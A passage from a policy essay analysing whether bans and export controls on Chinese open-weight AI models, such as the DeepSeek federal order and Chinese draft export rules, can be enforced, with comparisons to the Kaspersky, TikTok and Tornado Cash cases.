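| A service running DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | No | Ask the contractor, or compare weights |
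| A service running another model trained on R1's answers | No | Ask the contractor |
| Ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | No | Ask the contractor |

The chatbot is clearly covered, and the service on an American cloud almost certainly is. The other two are harder to classify. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so a product can contain DeepSeek's work under another company's name. The last kind of product contains no model, but its developer used DeepSeek to build it. If the department meant to include it, contractors would have to know which tools every programmer had used, including their suppliers' programmers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking third-party products a major challenge.

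The Kaspersky directive is a close precedent for the DeepSeek ban in law and purpose, but it had not removed every copy even after seven years. DeepSeek's app should disappear from agencies faster than Kaspersky's software did, because many offices had already banned it. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) lists earlier restrictions by the Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State.

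Copies of DeepSeek's weights inside other products will probably last longer, and outsiders will not be able to count them because, unlike the antivirus programs that Bitsight counted, a copy of R1 on a contractor's server never connects to its maker's servers. The order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until they finish removing DeepSeek, but monitoring will reveal only the products that use DeepSeek's own servers.

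The order may have its largest effect on customers it does not cover. Suppose a software company saves $200,000 a year by using DeepSeek's weights instead of a more expensive model, and sells $3 million of software a year to federal agencies. It will give up the saving to keep the sales. Maintaining separate versions for government and private customers costs money, so the company may remove DeepSeek from the private version too. The fall in German use of Kaspersky after the American decision of 2024 fits this pattern, although other events also contributed.

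### Blacklisting the developers

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, describes four measures that officials considered in 2025: putting several Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, issuing a security warning about the labs, making American hosts liable for Chinese models, and writing supply-chain rules against them. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared, and other officials revived the proposals.

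The Entity List proposal had advanced furthest. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but in June 2026 the administration was still holding back to avoid friction with Beijing.

A listing would not require anyone to delete a model, because the list mainly restricts what companies supply to a listed firm. As Stan explains, American suppliers need licences, which are hard to get, before they can sell to it. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but downloading DeepSeek's weights does not involve selling DeepSeek anything. A listing might still worry a company's lawyers, especially if its engineers exchange technical information with the lab.

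Kaspersky's case cannot show how large that deterrent effect would be, because the department listed Kaspersky's British company at about the same time as it banned American sales. A listing's more direct effect is to make it harder for a lab to buy American chips and services, which could slow the development of its next model without affecting the current one.

A listing that makes chips scarcer may slow a lab's training, but it may also have the unwelcome side effect of giving the lab more reason to publish its models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups publish weights partly because they have too few chips to serve many customers while also training new models. Others can run a published model on their own machines, so the start-up gains attention without needing chips to serve them.

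According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, American officials accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that steal intellectual property this way on a large scale. The same officials defended ordinary distillation and open-weight models in general, so they were preparing a case against particular companies, not against publishing weights.

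Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, is the nearest example of sanctions on software, and its weekly transactions fell by 72 percent after it was sanctioned. A similar order against Moonshot would probably reduce the use of downloaded models by less, because a mixer becomes less useful as other people leave and a model does not. The sanctions might be more likely to survive a court challenge, though, because Moonshot can claim to own its weights.

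But if the Treasury relied on IEEPA, it would face the objection that defeated the TikTok orders of 2020, which is that the statute does not let a president restrict imports of informational materials, whatever their format. The source-code cases do not settle whether a file of model weights is more like a book or more like a machine, so a court would have to decide.

### Making hosts liable

The shelved executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee a model's security, because testers can't try every possible input and a hidden flaw might appear only after one particular phrase.

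A host would therefore have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a cloud company earns $5 million a year by running Kimi K3 for customers, and a serious breach would cost it $1 billion. Hosting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a breach is below:

$5,000,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200

The true chance might be far lower, but a company that can't estimate it may drop the model. The order could then have much the same effect as a ban, even though it doesn't contain one. Most American users of K3 would lose their usual access, because few own the hardware to run it.

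The effect of a ban on hosting AI models would depend on whether companies expect it to be enforced. TikTok's hosts resumed service soon after Trump promised not to punish them. An executive order on AI hosting would be easier to undo than the TikTok law, since the next president could revoke it. But if customers could sue a host after a breach, a president's promise not to enforce the order would protect the host much less.

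The order's effect also depends on whether it covers companies that only store models. If it did, Hugging Face would have to vouch for a large share of what its users download, and it would probably delete many Chinese models. If the order covered only companies that run models, anyone could still download an 8-billion-parameter Chinese model and run it on a laptop.

Such an order might be harder to defend in court than the TikTok law. The Supreme Court upheld that law because TikTok could pass data on 170 million Americans to China. That danger largely disappears when an American company runs Chinese weights on its own machines. The government would have to base its case on hidden flaws in the models or on how Moonshot had made them. If a court wanted evidence of a ban's benefits, as Judge Beeler did in the WeChat case, a statement that models may contain malware might not be enough.

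The draft supply-chain rules would have used the Commerce Department's powers to protect domestic supply chains, apparently the same kind it used against Kaspersky in 2024. The Kaspersky case took almost three years, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after K2.6. An investigation of a single model would therefore finish long after its users had moved to newer ones, so the rules would have to name companies or set general criteria. They would also lack the Kaspersky order's main source of pressure, the loss of updates, because a model keeps working without them.

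The security warning would have had the least legal force. Germany's 2022 warning against Kaspersky is the obvious comparison, but Bitsight's figures begin too late to show that warning's immediate effect. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other agencies did issue an advisory about DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the advisory accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. That accusation concerns how the companies built their products, not whether the products are safe to use.

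The White House has so far kept open-weight models out of its general AI policy. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and that the framework explicitly places no restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that limits on Chinese models were a separate fight over access and purchasing. A source in the earlier Axios report said that purchasing rules, the threat of listings and public pressure were already having a "slower and more durable" effect than a ban.

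### Punishing users

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much harsher approach in January 2025, soon after R1 became famous. His bill would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Downloading weights from a Chinese company would probably have counted as importing them. Congress has not passed the bill.

Unlike every other American proposal, this one would apply to the person who has the copy. To enforce it, the government would have to find that person. Someone who runs a small model offline leaves little trace after downloading it, and may have got the file from a friend instead. Brazil had the same difficulty enforcing its daily fine for using a VPN to reach X.

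Companies would very likely obey such a law anyway. They have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them, and few models would save them enough money to justify risking prison. The law might also deter the volunteers who compress models and write the software to run them. Prosecuting a few well-known developers is far more practical than finding thousands of users, although the cases against Philip Zimmermann over PGP and Roman Storm over Tornado Cash did not remove either program.

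### China's draft export rules

China is better placed than the United States to stop the release of new Chinese model weights, because it can give orders to the companies that make them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list, with public comment open until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to a model through an app, a website or a programming interface.

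The distinction makes sense for enforcement because a Chinese company can suspend a foreign customer's account on its own servers at any time, but can't take back weights once they are abroad. Beijing therefore gives up little by allowing hosted access. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) includes comments made to Reuters by Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, who sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

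The draft identifies large-model technology by several tests. They include at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would pass the size test, while K2.6, with about 1 trillion, would not. The training test would be harder to reach. A common approximation is that training takes 6 operations for each active parameter and each token of text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so a model like it would reach the limit after:

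10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104,000,000,000) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is several times as much text as developers had reported using by 2025, although the formula leaves out later stages of training. The size test is therefore likely to matter more for models built like K3. A developer could avoid the size test by making its next model slightly smaller than 2 trillion parameters, but the draft would still cover the model if it met the top-ten test. Reuters found that the draft doesn't say which rankings count.

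These rules would stop short of banning the publication of weights. They would not cover technology that is already public, including K3, and the commerce ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports. But a company that needs a licence would have to apply before publishing, so officials could refuse or delay. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports prohibitions only for narrower categories, such as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

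Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers in advance, including licences that let others use their technology abroad. Publishing weights normally gives everyone such a licence, so a cautious developer might register before releasing them. EconoTimes reported that researchers at large Chinese labs were also asking whether the rules covered training or running a model on foreign-owned servers.

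Webster argued in August that the Chinese government could already stop a model's release by legal or other means. Because it had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he concluded that it did not consider their risk unacceptable. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American services. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

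Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to block releases of downloadable models, because the state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach many people. He considers fear of cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason. British and American government evaluators found in July that K3 performed well below other frontier models at cyber tasks, which may help explain why officials let Moonshot publish it. They might block a much more capable successor.

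US export rules on encryption in the 1990s suggest what effect tighter Chinese controls on AI models would have. Netscape obeyed the rules and sold foreigners a browser with weaker encryption, while PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, spread abroad without a licence. The large Chinese labs are more like Netscape than Zimmermann, and would almost certainly obey because they have offices, investors and domestic licences to lose. A model could still leak, as LLaMA did, but one leak a year would supply far fewer models than regular official releases.

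### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited apps that use AI to undress people in pictures, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission. The ban, introduced by an amendment that took effect in July, is based on what a model does, regardless of who made it.

Apps that run on a company's servers should be the easiest to remove, at least if the company or its store wants to keep doing business in Europe. General image models will be harder, because most of those a European watchdog tested earlier in 2026 would also undress a woman in an image on request. Civitai's experience suggests that removing the most obvious tools will inconvenience casual users, but that some of the files will reappear elsewhere. Repeating the watchdog's test in mid-2027 would show whether hosts had changed what they offer, but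 not how many people still use copies at home.

### Would a ban on Chinese open-weight models work?

Opponents of a ban often say it must fail because nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. There is strong evidence that copies survive, as they did with LLaMA and the models of real people that Civitai deleted.

Whether surviving copies make a ban fail depends on the ban's purpose. A single copy is enough to defeat a ban meant to keep a criminal group from using a small model to write malicious code. If the purpose is to get hospitals and power companies to stop depending on software that might contain hidden flaws, copies on hobbyists' drives hardly matter. The DeepSeek order has this second kind of purpose, so it can succeed while R1 remains easy to download.

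Supporters reply that companies will comply even if enforcement is weak. Companies do avoid legal risks that many private users would ignore. More than half of the American organisations that Bitsight observed stopped contacting Kaspersky's servers in 2024, although they could legally keep the program. Apple and Google were similarly cautious about restoring TikTok.

Kaspersky's customers could easily buy another antivirus program, but a company that uses a Chinese model because it is cheap may find the alternatives much more expensive. In July Axios described powerful American open models as limited at best compared with cheaper and more practical Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models were largely the same models. Under a ban, some companies would pay more for a closed American model and others would settle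 for a weaker open one. A few might send their work to a host abroad, although a large company would have trouble hiding this from its auditors.

American developers of closed models would gain from this displacement, which makes some people suspicious of the proposal. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs want the government to remove their open-source competition. An Axios source said that such labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Axios that he had not been in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models. A company's commercial interest doesn't prove its security argument wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for independent evidence.

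Another argument for restrictions is that they can target future releases, even though old copies will survive. This argument is sound but incomplete. Models become outdated quickly, and someone with nothing newer than K3 would fall further behind the best hosted models every few months. If developers stopped releasing new weights, the number of surviving copies would matter less each year.

However, an American ban on hosting or use would not stop new weights from appearing. Moonshot publishes worldwide and could continue even if every American company stopped using its models. It might lose some paying customers, but attention from investors and users elsewhere would still give it reasons to publish. Beijing could stop the releases directly, and American chip controls could slow training. People who want fewer powerful weights in circulation therefore have a stronger case for controlling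 supply than for banning American hosting or use.

A ban on hosting has a better chance of limiting what people can do with a model like K3, which is already public but too large to run on home computers. That advantage lasts only until a model that runs on a laptop can do the same work.

There is little direct evidence yet on how American companies respond to restrictions on a model they can legally keep. The DeepSeek order could supply some, because contractors have to remove DeepSeek from what they sell to civilian agencies but not from what they sell to private customers. If most contractors drop it from both, as some multinational companies seem to have done with Kaspersky, supporters of a ban will have good evidence that companies go further than the law requires. If contractors keep separate versions, the price advantage of Chinese models is probably large enough that only a direct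 prohibition would get private companies to drop them.
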